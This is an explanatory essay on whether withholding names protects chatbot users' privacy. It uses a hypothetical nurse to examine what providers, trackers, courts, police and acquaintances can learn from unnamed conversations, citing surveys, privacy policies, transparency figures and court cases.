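# Can users protect themselves by withholding names in chatbot conversations?

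## What leaving out a name removes, and from whom

People talk to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT about illness, trauma and legal trouble. Many leave out their names and believe this keeps them anonymous. They can accept someone reading their words as long as the reader cannot tell who wrote them.

In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States who discussed their mental health with chatbots, and ten withheld, disguised or otherwise protected personal details. One Reddit user, in a post collected for *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), called the problem a "story" and used a made-up name. Such precautions are less common among chatbot users in general. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at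 least monthly, and 27% had removed sensitive information from their prompts. Most of those who described their method felt confident it was enough.

In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report that 34% of US adults use chatbots for some health purpose, and 18% use them for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. The health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 41% of those who use AI for health information had uploaded personal medical material such as test results or doctors' notes. Of the people who had shared such material, 65% were worried about its privacy. Leaving out their names seems sensible for these people, because they have to describe their symptoms to get a useful answer but don't have to say who they are.

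A hypothetical user is a 41-year-old nurse in a town of 30,000. She has Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. A colleague assaulted her, and next month a court will hear her custody case. She types all of this into a chatbot, leaving out her name, and asks what she should do.

### The terms

A *direct identifier* is a detail that identifies one person by itself, such as a full name, an email address or a phone number. An *indirect identifier* is a detail that many people share but that helps to single someone out when combined with others, as the nurse's age, job and town do. Garfinkel, Near and colleagues (2023) define a direct identifier relative to a context in *De-Identifying Government Datasets*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An unusual first name, for example, may identify one person on a hospital ward but not in a large city. They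 also warn that the distinction is hard to maintain, because "all information is potentially identifying information".

Much like the nurse, the typical cautious chatbot user seems to withhold direct identifiers but share indirect ones. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 65.9% were "not at all" willing to give a chatbot their contact details, even where the task called for them. Only 20.9% said the same of their health and medical history, and 9.5% said it of general demographic facts such as age and gender. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, found similar results among 267 US users, who were most guarded about credit card, social security and phone numbers and more willing to share their preferences and relationships.

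Whether a detail identifies someone is separate from whether it is sensitive. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, ran a commercial detector of personal identifiers over real conversations with GPT models. It flagged nothing in a message asking how much cannabis to put into a glass of milk for microdosing, though the message disclosed drug use. The detector did flag something in over 70% of the queries, but that overstates how often people identify themselves. Most of the hits were names of people and organisations, and names appeared most often in requests for stories and role-play. Email and street addresses were among the rarest finds. Personal context is far more common than these rare identifiers. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information of some kind in 34.5% of 1.24 million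 messages donated by ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan.

The *anonymity set* is the group of people who fit everything a reader knows about the unnamed author. If the reader knows only that the author is a nurse in a particular town, the set is every nurse in that town. If the reader also learns that she is 41, the set shrinks to the nurses of that age. The set depends on the reader as much as on the text. If the author mentions that she has Crohn's disease, a ward manager who knows which of the staff have it is left with fewer candidates than a stranger would be. Further true details can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged, so a reader who keeps notes never has to reconsider someone already ruled out. The size of the set can also overstate the author's protection. If ten people fit but the reader has good reason to think one of them is far more likely than the rest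 to be the author, she is much less protected than she would be if all ten were equally likely.

A person is *anonymous* to a reader who cannot pick her out of her anonymity set, like the author of an unsigned note in a hospital's suggestion box. She is *pseudonymous* if she uses a stand-in label that stays the same across messages. Some participants in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025), a study of people who had lived with depression, signed up for apps with email addresses that did not reveal their real identities. They were pseudonymous because the company could not get a name from the address but could put everything from that address in one file. Garfinkel and colleagues note that a lasting pseudonym often makes it easier to identify the person by other means, since every new message adds to the same file. Few of the people whom Malki and colleagues surveyed had taken even this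 step when they opened their accounts.

*Re-identification* means finding out which real person an unnamed record or text belongs to. Garfinkel and colleagues give the example of a hospital that deletes the names from a list of medical test results but keeps the rooms and times of the visits. Anyone who has a second list with rooms, times and names can put the names back. Because nobody can know whether such a list exists, they recommend against using the word "anonymization". *Redaction* means removing or replacing identifying details before someone else sees a text. A user who leaves out her name is redacting her own message as she writes it.

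Two numbers measure how well an attempt at re-identification works. *Precision* is the share of the names an attack puts forward that are correct. *Recall* is the share of people it names correctly among all those it could have named. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) stripped the identifying links from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News and had a language model search the web for each person. The model put forward 251 names, of which 226 were right, and mostly abstained on the rest. Precision was 226 out of 251, or 90%, and recall was 226 out of 338, or 67%. All of these users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names beforehand, which, as Lermen and colleagues point out, made them easier to find than most. An attacker can usually raise precision by answering only when confident, but this lowers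 recall. For the nurse, recall is the chance that an attack finds her. Whoever receives a name from the attack can use precision to judge how far to trust it, and when precision is low, another nurse in the town may get the blame for her message.

### Four readers

Whether a message is anonymous depends on who reads it. The nurse's message could have at least four kinds of reader, and each starts with different information.

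The provider includes the company that runs the chatbot and the contractors it hires to review conversations. It receives the message first, directly from the user. In the UK survey, 91.0% thought it possible that a developer's staff would read a user's chats, though only 39.8% had considered this before. The Reddit posts show the same worry about developers with access to the dialogues. Users can do little about this. Participants interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) who tried to manage their privacy could only choose among the settings the platforms offered or change platforms, as one did by keeping mental health conversations to Anthropic's Claude. Leaving out a name is one of the few precautions that need no cooperation from the company.

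Courts, police and opposing parties are the second kind of reader. In the nurse's case they include the other parent's lawyer in the custody dispute and, if she reports the assault, the investigators and her colleague's defence. In the same UK survey, 93.4% thought it possible for the authorities to use chats as evidence, and 46.4% had considered it before. These readers often already know the user's name, as the custody lawyer does, and want to find out what she wrote, whereas a curious stranger has a text and wants to find out who wrote it.

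Some strangers obtain only the text. Zaman and Garimella describe how chat logs now reach researchers and public datasets, usually after someone has removed the names on the assumption that the rest is safe to share. WildChat, the collection that Mireshghallah and colleagues studied, holds a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to a chatbot. Anyone who downloads it gets almost nothing but the text, though it also records each user's country and a scrambled form of the network address. By contrast, a thief who copies a provider's whole user database may get names and email addresses along with the chats, and so know much of what the provider knows.

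The last readers are people who already know her, such as the other parent, the colleague, her manager or her sister. Any of them might pick up her phone or come across a leaked conversation. They know things that are in no database, such as who was on shift the night of the assault, and they may already be thinking of her when they start reading. For many users, these readers matter most. The users in the Reddit study turned to ChatGPT partly to keep their troubles from other people, and then worried about the company.

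Different precautions protect against different readers, and users do not always say which reader they have in mind. A participant in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* diligently cleared the browsing history on a phone, which helps against a relative who picks up the phone but does little about what the website has stored. Using an email address with no name in it gives the website less identifying information but does little against that relative. The same person can also be more than one kind of reader. The other parent in the custody case is an opposing party who may get documents through a court, and also someone who lived with the nurse and knows how she talks about her illness.

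### The argument

Hardly anyone who leaves out a name has worked through a proof that it will help. The belief is usually as short as one respondent's remark to Malki and colleagues that chatbots cannot threaten your privacy if you "keep anything personal to yourself". But it needs several things to be true, and they are easier to test one at a time. In the nurse's voice the argument goes like this:

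1. The conversation reaches its readers with nothing else attached that says who I am.
2. The details I give fit many people.
3. The way I write does not point to me.
4. A model trained on my words will not return them tied to me.
5. Unless someone learns who I am, the disclosure cannot hurt me.

Therefore, leaving out my name protects me.

The first premise concerns what accompanies the text, and it would be true only of a reader who received the nurse's paragraphs without a login, payment, device record or network address that led back to her. The provider's record that connects a conversation to such identifiers is its *account linkage*. Because the readers receive the conversation by different routes, the premise has to be checked separately for each of them.

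The second is a claim about the size of the anonymity set. It requires that many people fit all of the nurse's details together, and that they still do after the reader adds whatever he knows from elsewhere. The premise probably feels safe because each detail is ordinary on its own. There are many nurses, many people with Crohn's disease and many parents with a custody hearing next month.

Premise three concerns the manner of a message rather than its content: spelling, punctuation, sentence length, pet phrases, and the topics a person keeps coming back to. *Authorship attribution* is deciding who wrote a text from its style and content, and *stylometry* is the study of style alone. To use either against the nurse, a reader needs other writing known to be hers, such as old emails or forum posts, to compare with her message. The other parent has years of her text messages, but a stranger would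 have to find a sample first.

The fourth premise concerns conversations that providers may use to train later models. It is that even if a model repeats one of her sentences to somebody, the sentence won't come with anything that leads to her. *Memorization* is when a model stores particular training text closely enough to reproduce it, and *extraction* is when an outsider gets the model to output that text. Users seem to have thought more about storage than extraction. In the UK survey, 51.7% of respondents had considered that a model might retain information after it was deleted, and 26.5% had considered that a skilled user might force a chatbot to reveal other people's chats.

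Together, these four premises establish at most that no reader will find out who the nurse is. To conclude that she is protected, the argument needs the fifth premise, which assumes that every harm depends on someone identifying her. That assumption excludes cases where a company never learns her name but still treats her differently because of what she typed, for example by selling an advertiser the fact that this user has a bowel disease. Malki and colleagues presented a very similar scenario to their respondents, and 39.3% had considered it before.

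Not every premise matters for every reader, so an objection may defeat the argument for one reader but not for another. If the first premise fails for the provider, it hardly matters whether the nurse's details are common or her style is plain, because the provider has a quicker way to find her. For a stranger with a text file, the second and third premises matter most.

A careful user would want to defend a weaker claim, that leaving out her name protects her against some readers and protects her more than doing nothing. This claim can be true even if some of the five premises are false. Suppose her conversation turns up in a file with a million others. If it includes her name, anyone who searches the file for that name finds her in a second. If it doesn't, someone has to read the details and work out whom they fit. Lermen and colleagues call the protection that comes from such effort *practical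 obscurity*, meaning that identification is possible in theory but takes too much work for anyone to attempt on a large scale. They argue that with language models it now takes little work. So even the weaker claim depends on how much work identification takes now and how badly a particular reader wants to find her.

The comparison with doing nothing also assumes that the message stays the same. If the nurse would write the same paragraphs with or without her name, leaving it out can hardly make things worse. But people may write different messages when they withhold their names. Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees who hid their details said that doing so made them far more comfortable with emotional disclosures. If the nurse mentions the assault only because she feels anonymous, testing the weaker claim also requires comparing her message with one that leaves out both her name and the assault.

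## What the provider already knows about an unnamed user

Suppose the nurse uses ChatGPT on her phone, with a free account she opened two years ago. She checks that her message contains no names, then sends it. Her first premise would be true of OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, only if the message arrived with nothing attached that could be traced to her.

### What arrives with the message

OpenAI already has some information about a user with an account before she starts a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company collects an account holder's name, contact information, login credentials, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. A free user may have given little more than an email address or a phone number, but either is a direct identifier. A subscriber also gives billing details, which usually include a real name.

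When she sends a message from her phone, OpenAI also receives her network address (the number that identifies her internet connection), the date and time, her time zone, and the device's type, operating system, identifiers and name. Many people name their phones after themselves. OpenAI works out her general area from the network address, and gets her precise location from the phone's GPS if she has allowed it.

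The conversation then joins everything else she has asked from the same account. She may have been less careful in those earlier chats. If she once asked ChatGPT to improve a job application, that chat probably includes her name and her hospital's name.

A privacy policy covers whatever a company might collect, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI stores all of these items with every message. But the login alone is enough to disprove the premise, even if most of the other items are missing.

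The other large providers collect much the same information. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google can take a Gemini user's location from the home or work address in her Google Account. On a phone, it may also collect call and message logs, contacts and screen content, depending on her permissions. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* already listed names, email addresses and phone numbers from sign-up, along with network addresses and advertising identifiers. Meta's chatbot is built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so the account behind a chat may be a social media profile with photographs and friends. Meta combines information from any of these accounts that a person has added to its shared Accounts Center (Meta, 2025).

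Conversations linked to an account aren't always linked to a legal name. Someone with a free account and an email address that reveals nothing about her is pseudonymous to the provider. Her internet company could match her network address to a subscriber, but OpenAI normally can't do so by itself. The next section discusses whether a court can make the two companies cooperate. A user who sets up her account carefully therefore keeps some protection against the provider, but few people do this, and a name can reach the provider in several other ways.

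### How a name gets in anyway

Uploading a file is probably the easiest way to give a name away by accident. Many of the people KFF surveyed had uploaded medical documents, and a page of blood test results normally has the patient's name and date of birth at the top. A photograph of the page is no safer. Google, for example, runs its Lens software on images added to Gemini chats to identify what they show and read any text.

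Memory features carry details from one conversation into another. Gemini can draw on a user's past chats, including sensitive information in them, and users can see a summary of what it has stored by asking "What do you know about me?" Even if the nurse leaves her name out of the conversation about the assault, a memory feature may connect that conversation to another chat that contains her name. OpenAI also offers memory across chats, and lists saved memories and conversations as separate items that users can delete.

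A connected mailbox reveals the user's name almost immediately, since nearly every email in it is addressed to her. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, new wording in the version of Anthropic's privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 makes whatever Claude retrieves from a connected service part of the user's "Inputs", the same category as the text she types. If the nurse asks Claude to find the date of her hearing in her email, the lawyer's letter, with her name, the other parent's name and the case number, becomes part of the conversation as if she had pasted it there.

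Other people can also supply her name. ChatGPT users can connect their phone's contacts. OpenAI then uploads the address book and checks who in it also uses its services. If the nurse's sister does this, OpenAI receives an entry that probably has the nurse's full name next to her phone number and email address. OpenAI says the purpose is to help people find each other, and nothing in its policy suggests that it uses address books to put names to pseudonymous accounts. But it would have the information to do so for anyone who signed up with a number or address that their family knows.

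A work email address can also reveal an account to the user's employer. OpenAI may tell an employer that someone has opened an account with one of its addresses. Anthropic's July policy, in ConductAtlas's copy, allows the company to link such an account to the employer's Anthropic account. A nurse who signs up with her hospital address gives the provider an identifier and may also alert her manager, who is much more likely than the provider to recognise her story.

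Finally, a provider can ask a user directly who she is. Anthropic may require users "in certain circumstances" to verify their age or identity. Depending on the method, it collects an image of a government identity document, a photo or video of the user, and a template of her facial geometry. An outside firm, Persona, processes these documents and face data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. OpenAI also uses outside companies for age and identity checks. Most users may never face such a check, but if they do, the provider or its contractor has much better evidence of their identity than a name typed into a chat, which could be false.

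### How long the link lasts

The link between a conversation and an account matters less if the provider soon deletes either, but by default the large providers keep both for a long time. The table gives their stated retention terms for ordinary consumer accounts.

| Provider | Ordinary chats | After the user deletes a chat | What can last longer | Training on chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Gone within 30 days | Copies already detached from the account for training; material kept for security or legal reasons | Yes, unless the user opts out |
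| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them | Gone within 30 days | Detached training copies, up to 5 years; flagged chats, up to 2 years; feedback, 5 years | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Google | 18 months, adjustable to 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Gone from the user's activity | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on |

Anthropic's retention periods come from its help page *How long do you store my data?*, which refers to users who "allow" the company to train on their chats, although the policy itself permits training unless the user opts out. Anthropic also keeps, for up to seven years, the scores that its automated safety systems give to flagged chats. At Google, turning off "Keep activity" cuts the storage of new chats to 72 hours, during which they stay with the account. Meta is vaguer about retention. Its *Privacy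 Matters* (2023, since updated) states that Meta's AIs may retain and use what people share in a chat, and ConductAtlas found no retention period for AI interactions in Meta's policy.

Giving feedback can override a user's privacy settings. If the nurse presses the thumbs-up on an answer, Anthropic may store the whole conversation and may use it to improve its models, even if she has opted out of training. Google collects up to the last 24 hours of her chats along with her feedback, even when "Keep activity" is off.

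These terms fit the findings of *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which compared the privacy policies of six American developers. The researchers used a coding scheme based mainly on California's consumer privacy law to analyze what each company's documents said about the data it collects and what it does with chats. All six appeared to train on users' conversations by default, and some kept them indefinitely. The training data could include uploaded files and the health and biometric information people disclosed in chats. The researchers also found that the policies often left out essential information about the companies' practices. A policy can therefore show that a company reserves the right to do something, but an omission is poor evidence that the company doesn't do it. Finding out what data leaves a user's device requires monitoring its network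 traffic.

### What other companies receive

*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a September 2026 manuscript by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues at IMDEA Networks in Madrid, examines the websites of nine chatbot services and the Android apps of the eight that have one. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, lists the services as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat and Meta AI. All nine included at least one outside advertising or tracking service, and the researchers counted 44 outside organisations. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps disclosed material from the conversation itself to such companies. This could be the chat's web address, its title, the user's prompt or a screenshot.

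According to Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity passed chat links, titles and sometimes entire prompts to trackers belonging to Google, Meta or TikTok. Rijo's *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (2026) reports that when a user made a Grok conversation shareable, the shared page sent TikTok a screenshot of it.

Conversation titles can leak unintentionally. Many chatbots write a short title for each conversation and display it as the title of the web page. A standard analytics script records the title of every page a visitor opens. This does little harm on a shop's website, but on a chatbot's website the script might record "Custody hearing after workplace assault". *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a separate measurement study of chatbot websites, traced many leaks to this kind of generic collection. It also found that a substantial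 number of platforms sent trackers the email address the user had registered with, which could let them connect the topic with a person.

Oliveira and colleagues found that the conversation material often travelled with persistent identifiers, which stay the same from one visit to the next. One is the cookie, a small file that lets a tracker recognise a returning browser. In AlphaGalileo's *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*, a release about the institute's first four services, the researchers reported that chat titles and links could go to companies such as Meta and Google together with cookies and other identifiers. Android phones also have an advertising ID, a number that different apps can read and the owner can reset. None of these identifiers is a name, but if the nurse has logged in to Facebook from the same browser, Meta may well be able to tell whose browser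 it is. It would then know more about the unnamed author than a stranger who finds the text.

Smaller services can expose more to outside companies. In *Tracking Conversations*, an April 2026 study, researchers opened test accounts on 20 chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded the traffic. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company. Three of them, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent the full text of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records how visitors use a website. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, notes that none of the three named Clarity in its privacy policy. Microsoft's own Copilot also used Clarity, but the researchers found only message identifiers, not readable text, in what it sent.

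How much this exposes users of the bigger services is disputed. After the Madrid group published its first results in May, ndurner objected in *LeakyLM* that the report was more dramatic than its evidence, noting that the researchers conceded they had no evidence yet of trackers reading conversations. A tracker can read a conversation only if the link it receives opens without a login, and ndurner argued that in the May results this could apply only to Grok and some configurations of Perplexity. That seems a fair limit on the claim about whole conversations, though the later manuscript again describes several providers whose chat links lacked access controls. It does less to address the worry about titles, since a title can disclose the assault or the custody case without anyone opening the link.

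Users can only partly control this. According to Rijo, rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the outside services active. One ChatGPT user has sued OpenAI in California for allegedly disclosing her queries to Meta and Google. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that she consented, because its terms and privacy policy tell users that their prompts "may be disclosed to third parties".

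Some providers also use account information to choose ads. OpenAI shows ads to people on its free plan and on Go, a paid plan. In Europe, it asks for consent before using past chats to select ads, but without consent it can still use the current chat, the user's location and the time of day. Advertisers get totals such as views and clicks, and OpenAI may receive records from them of what a user has bought. To use these records for personal targeting, OpenAI must match the customer to an account, which it can do with a login or device identifier even if the chat contains no name.

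Meta has used conversations with its AI to choose posts and ads since December 2025. It excludes several topics from ad selection, including health, religion and sexual orientation. That exclusion would cover the nurse's Crohn's disease, but custody disputes aren't on Meta's list. Google states that it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads. Anthropic states in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that Claude has no ads and that the company doesn't sell users' data.

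Meta's terms used to give users a reason to leave out their names. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* records that Meta once promised not to share identifying information, such as a username, with third parties unless the user had included it in her messages to the AI. Meta has since removed this promise from its terms. This doesn't show that Meta now shares usernames, but users can no longer rely on the promise.

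### The people who read chats

A defender of the nurse's precaution could accept all of this and reply that she was worried about a person reading her message and knowing it was hers, not about a database. The employees and contractors who read chats often see less than the provider's computers store, so the provider can hold data that identifies her without the person reading her message knowing who she is.

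Google has people read a subset of Gemini chats to judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and to write better ones. Some reviewers work for outside companies, and Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to those companies. Anthropic makes a similar commitment in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. When it uses chats to improve its models, it removes the link to the user ID before any review, and only a few staff have access. Outside that process, Anthropic's employees can't open a conversation by default, unless the user submitted it as feedback or the company needs to enforce its rules. Designated members of its safety team handle enforcement cases on a need-to-know basis.

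These safeguards protect users even though the company still holds the same data. A curious employee who can't search for a neighbour's chats is a much smaller threat than one who can. If the account is detached, a reviewer who sees the nurse's message has only her words and perhaps a few technical details to identify her by.

The protection is weakest where a safety system has flagged a chat, because the company may then want to know whose it is. The nurse has broken no rules, but an automated system could misread a description of an assault. Under the older version of its policy, Anthropic separated flagged content from the user ID before training its safety systems on it, but could reconnect the two to enforce its rules against the user. OpenAI promises not to try to re-identify information it has de-identified, unless the law requires it.

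In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI over its use of outside reviewers. They allege that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations, because "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI tells users in its policy that it discloses personal data to vendors, including providers of "support and safety services", who may use it only to carry out their duties to the company. It could also argue that users consented, as it has in the separate case over Meta and Google. The complaint doesn't depend on whether the reviewers knew whose chats they were reading. Someone can object to a stranger reading about her assault even if the stranger will never learn her name, although the cautious users described earlier were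 willing to accept this.

For those users, leaving out a name helps most in the copies that providers have detached from accounts, which can also be the copies that last longest. Anthropic may keep them for up to five years and Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. OpenAI and Google can both keep detached copies after the user deletes the original. Disconnecting a reviewed chat from the account hides the user's identity from the reviewer, but Google says it also means that deleting the account's activity no longer deletes that chat.

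Google keeps some related data with these copies, such as the user's language, type of device and location. It reduces the location to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. The area alone would hide her among many people, but very few of them are likely to be 41-year-old nurses with Crohn's disease. A reader would still have to work out who she was. If she had signed the message, detaching her Google account would not by itself have removed her name, which could have stayed next to her description of the assault for three years in a copy that she couldn't delete.

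## How unnamed conversations reach courts, police and the public

The other parent's lawyer in the nurse's custody case already knows who she is and might want to see what she has asked ChatGPT. In a US civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant material before trial, which can include a chat history. This stage is called *discovery*.

The nurse's first premise failed for the provider because of her account. Outside the company, it depends on how the conversation got out.

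### The user's own device

Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) reviewed public records and local news for The Washington Post and found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years (*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). The real number is probably higher, because police and civil parties don't have to present everything they obtain. In many of these cases, the police or an opposing party found the transcripts on the user's own device, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*.

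In one of the 12 cases, police suspected a Missouri student of damaging 17 parked cars. He let them search his phone. On the night of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT, "Is there any way they could know it was me". He later pleaded guilty. US police generally need a warrant to search a phone if the owner refuses, but Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post that most people consent.

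Civil cases can expose more of a person's private life. A teenager who sued four social media companies over addiction and mental health problems had asked ChatGPT what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. The companies' lawyers obtained this and other intimate conversations, which ended up in the public record. Most readers don't know who he is because the court filings give only his initials, not because of anything he left out of his prompts. The companies' lawyers knew his name from the start.

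In a Michigan case, a tire company sued a former salesman, whose lawyer volunteered a complete search of his devices. The company found that he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could still retrieve an email he had deleted. In August 2026 the judge awarded the company some of its legal fees, calling the salesman's conduct "compelling evidence" that he had deliberately held back information. The nurse has nothing like this to hide, but the other parent's lawyer might argue that her state of mind after the assault is relevant to custody.

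A partner or relative can often read conversations without a court or a search, because chatbot apps usually stay logged in and list past conversations by title. The list also syncs across devices, so a tablet in the kitchen may show what the nurse typed on her phone at work. Whoever picks it up knows whose account it is, so leaving out her own name doesn't protect her. Leaving out her colleague's name might keep the reader from learning whom she is accusing, but a screen lock would protect her far better.

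### Asking the company for an account

Police can also seek data from the provider. Under OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2025), US authorities need a search warrant or its equivalent to get a user's conversations. This normally means persuading a judge that there is probable cause. For "non-content" data, they need only a subpoena, which is usually much easier to obtain. OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 counts the account user's name and email address as non-content data. Authorities can therefore get the name that a cautious user leaves out of her messages more easily than the messages themselves.

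The number of requests is small but growing quickly. The table combines figures from OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025 with the latest numbers on its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Both main kinds of request grew about elevenfold between the first period and the last. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed conversations from 84 accounts and non-content data from 307. The table leaves out US national security requests because companies are allowed to report them only in broad ranges. The service has hundreds of millions of users, so an ordinary user's chance of being the subject of a request is very low. The chance is higher for someone already involved in a criminal case,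 as the nurse would be if she reported the assault.

A pseudonymous account may only delay the authorities. Investigators could subpoena OpenAI for the network addresses the nurse used, then subpoena her internet provider for the subscriber's name. The two companies would never have to deal with each other. The subscriber's name might identify only her household or hospital, but someone who also knew what she wrote would have very few people left to consider.

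Private litigants can send subpoenas too. OpenAI accepts validly served civil requests, hands over only what the law permits, and notifies the user first where it can (OpenAI, 2026). The custody lawyer would probably find it simpler to ask the nurse for the conversations.

### Starting from the words

Investigators sometimes have a prompt and want to know who typed it. In 2025 Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, was trying to identify the administrator of several dark web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator told an undercover agent in a chat that he used ChatGPT, and shared some of his prompts and its answers. The agency obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to provide information about whoever had entered those prompts, including names, addresses, payment data and other conversations. Brewster (2025) revealed the warrant in the Forbes article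 *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, after a court in Maine unsealed it. OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet. Its contents aren't public, so it is hard to know how much it contributed to the arrest of a suspect.

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers this warrant properly limited. It covered only the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two long, specific answers, so it was very unlikely to catch a bystander. Pfefferkorn is more worried about what could follow. Police have used *keyword warrants* to ask Google to identify everyone who searched for a particular term. A warrant for everyone who looked up a street address might identify an arsonist, but it would also identify party guests and a pizza delivery driver. Police could use a similar warrant to ask a chatbot company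 to identify everyone who had discussed abortion.

OpenAI's policy requires that a request "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". A request that quotes a prompt word for word might well satisfy this. It is less clear how the company would treat a description that fits thousands of accounts.

Finding an account from a phrase in a conversation also depends on how easily OpenAI can search old conversations. OpenAI (2025) said in a court brief in its copyright dispute with news organisations that it compresses conversations for long-term storage and can't search their text without decompressing them first. The news organisations allege that OpenAI concealed for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If they are right, the search may be easier than the brief suggests.

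A warrant of this kind uses the text to find the account, so it works just as well on a message with no name in it. The chatbot's replies can identify a user as easily as the user's own messages. If the nurse pasted a paragraph of ChatGPT's advice into an email to her manager, an investigator with that email could try asking OpenAI which account had received the paragraph.

In a few cases OpenAI has itself reported users to the authorities. Its software scans conversations for signs of danger, and human reviewers check what is flagged and report the user if they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a Florida man who spent months telling ChatGPT how he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which alerted local police. The police used the information to identify the woman and found that he had been sending her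 anonymous texts. He pleaded guilty to charges over the threats and received eight years of probation. His case shows that anonymity can also protect dangerous people. For the nurse, the risk is a false alarm, for example if she wrote in anger about what she would like to do to her colleague. OpenAI declined to tell the Post how many users it had reported to police.

### Whether any privilege applies

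The nurse might expect her messages about her illness and custody case to be confidential, as they would be with a doctor or lawyer. A *privilege* is a legal rule that lets someone keep certain communications out of evidence even when they are relevant. US law has no special privilege for chatbot conversations, though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued for one. Laura Abelson, an expert on evidence law at Southern Methodist University, told the Post that without new rules courts were very unlikely to find such conversations privileged.

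Two federal courts considered whether chatbot conversations were legally protected from disclosure in February 2026 and reached different results, on rather different facts. In *United States v. Heppner*, a financial executive who knew he was under investigation for fraud asked Anthropic's Claude about possible defence strategies. Prosecutors obtained the conversations from his devices under a search warrant. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that attorney-client privilege didn't apply, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked him to consult it. According to the *AI Emerging Tech Brief* (2026) from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, the ruling also drew on terms that left his data open to disclosure in "claims, disputes, or litigation". Rakoff also rejected protection under the *work-product doctrine*, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

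In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman suing over employment discrimination without a lawyer used ChatGPT to help prepare her court filings. The defendants asked for all her AI logs. As Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) explains, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan held that the work-product doctrine protected both her questions and the chatbot's answers.

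The nurse has a lawyer, so her position looks closer to Heppner's, unless her lawyer told her to use the chatbot. If she represented herself, she could cite *Warner* for the messages she wrote to prepare for the hearing. Neither ruling gives her much basis for protecting what she wrote about Crohn's disease with no lawsuit in mind. Separate privileges cover doctors and therapists, but a user can't easily claim them for a conversation that involved neither. Other judges, including the state judges who decide most custody cases, are free to disagree with both rulings.

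### Twenty million conversations without names

The largest known court-ordered disclosure of chatbot conversations did not target any particular user. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training AI models on its articles, and other news organisations and book authors brought similar claims. The news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their work. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. The two sides eventually agreed on 20 million, which OpenAI describes in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) as a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. They then disputed whether the news organisations should get the whole sample or only those conversations relevant to their claims.

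OpenAI had already begun to de-identify the sample. In November 2025 it told users that the procedure removed personal identifying information and other sensitive material such as passwords. A month later, it stressed in a court brief that the procedure would remove names, contact information and numeric identifiers but wasn't designed to remove details that were "private but not directly identifying", such as medical or financial information. OpenAI also pointed out that when AOL published the searches of 650,000 unnamed users in 2006, two New York Times reporters worked out who one of them was.

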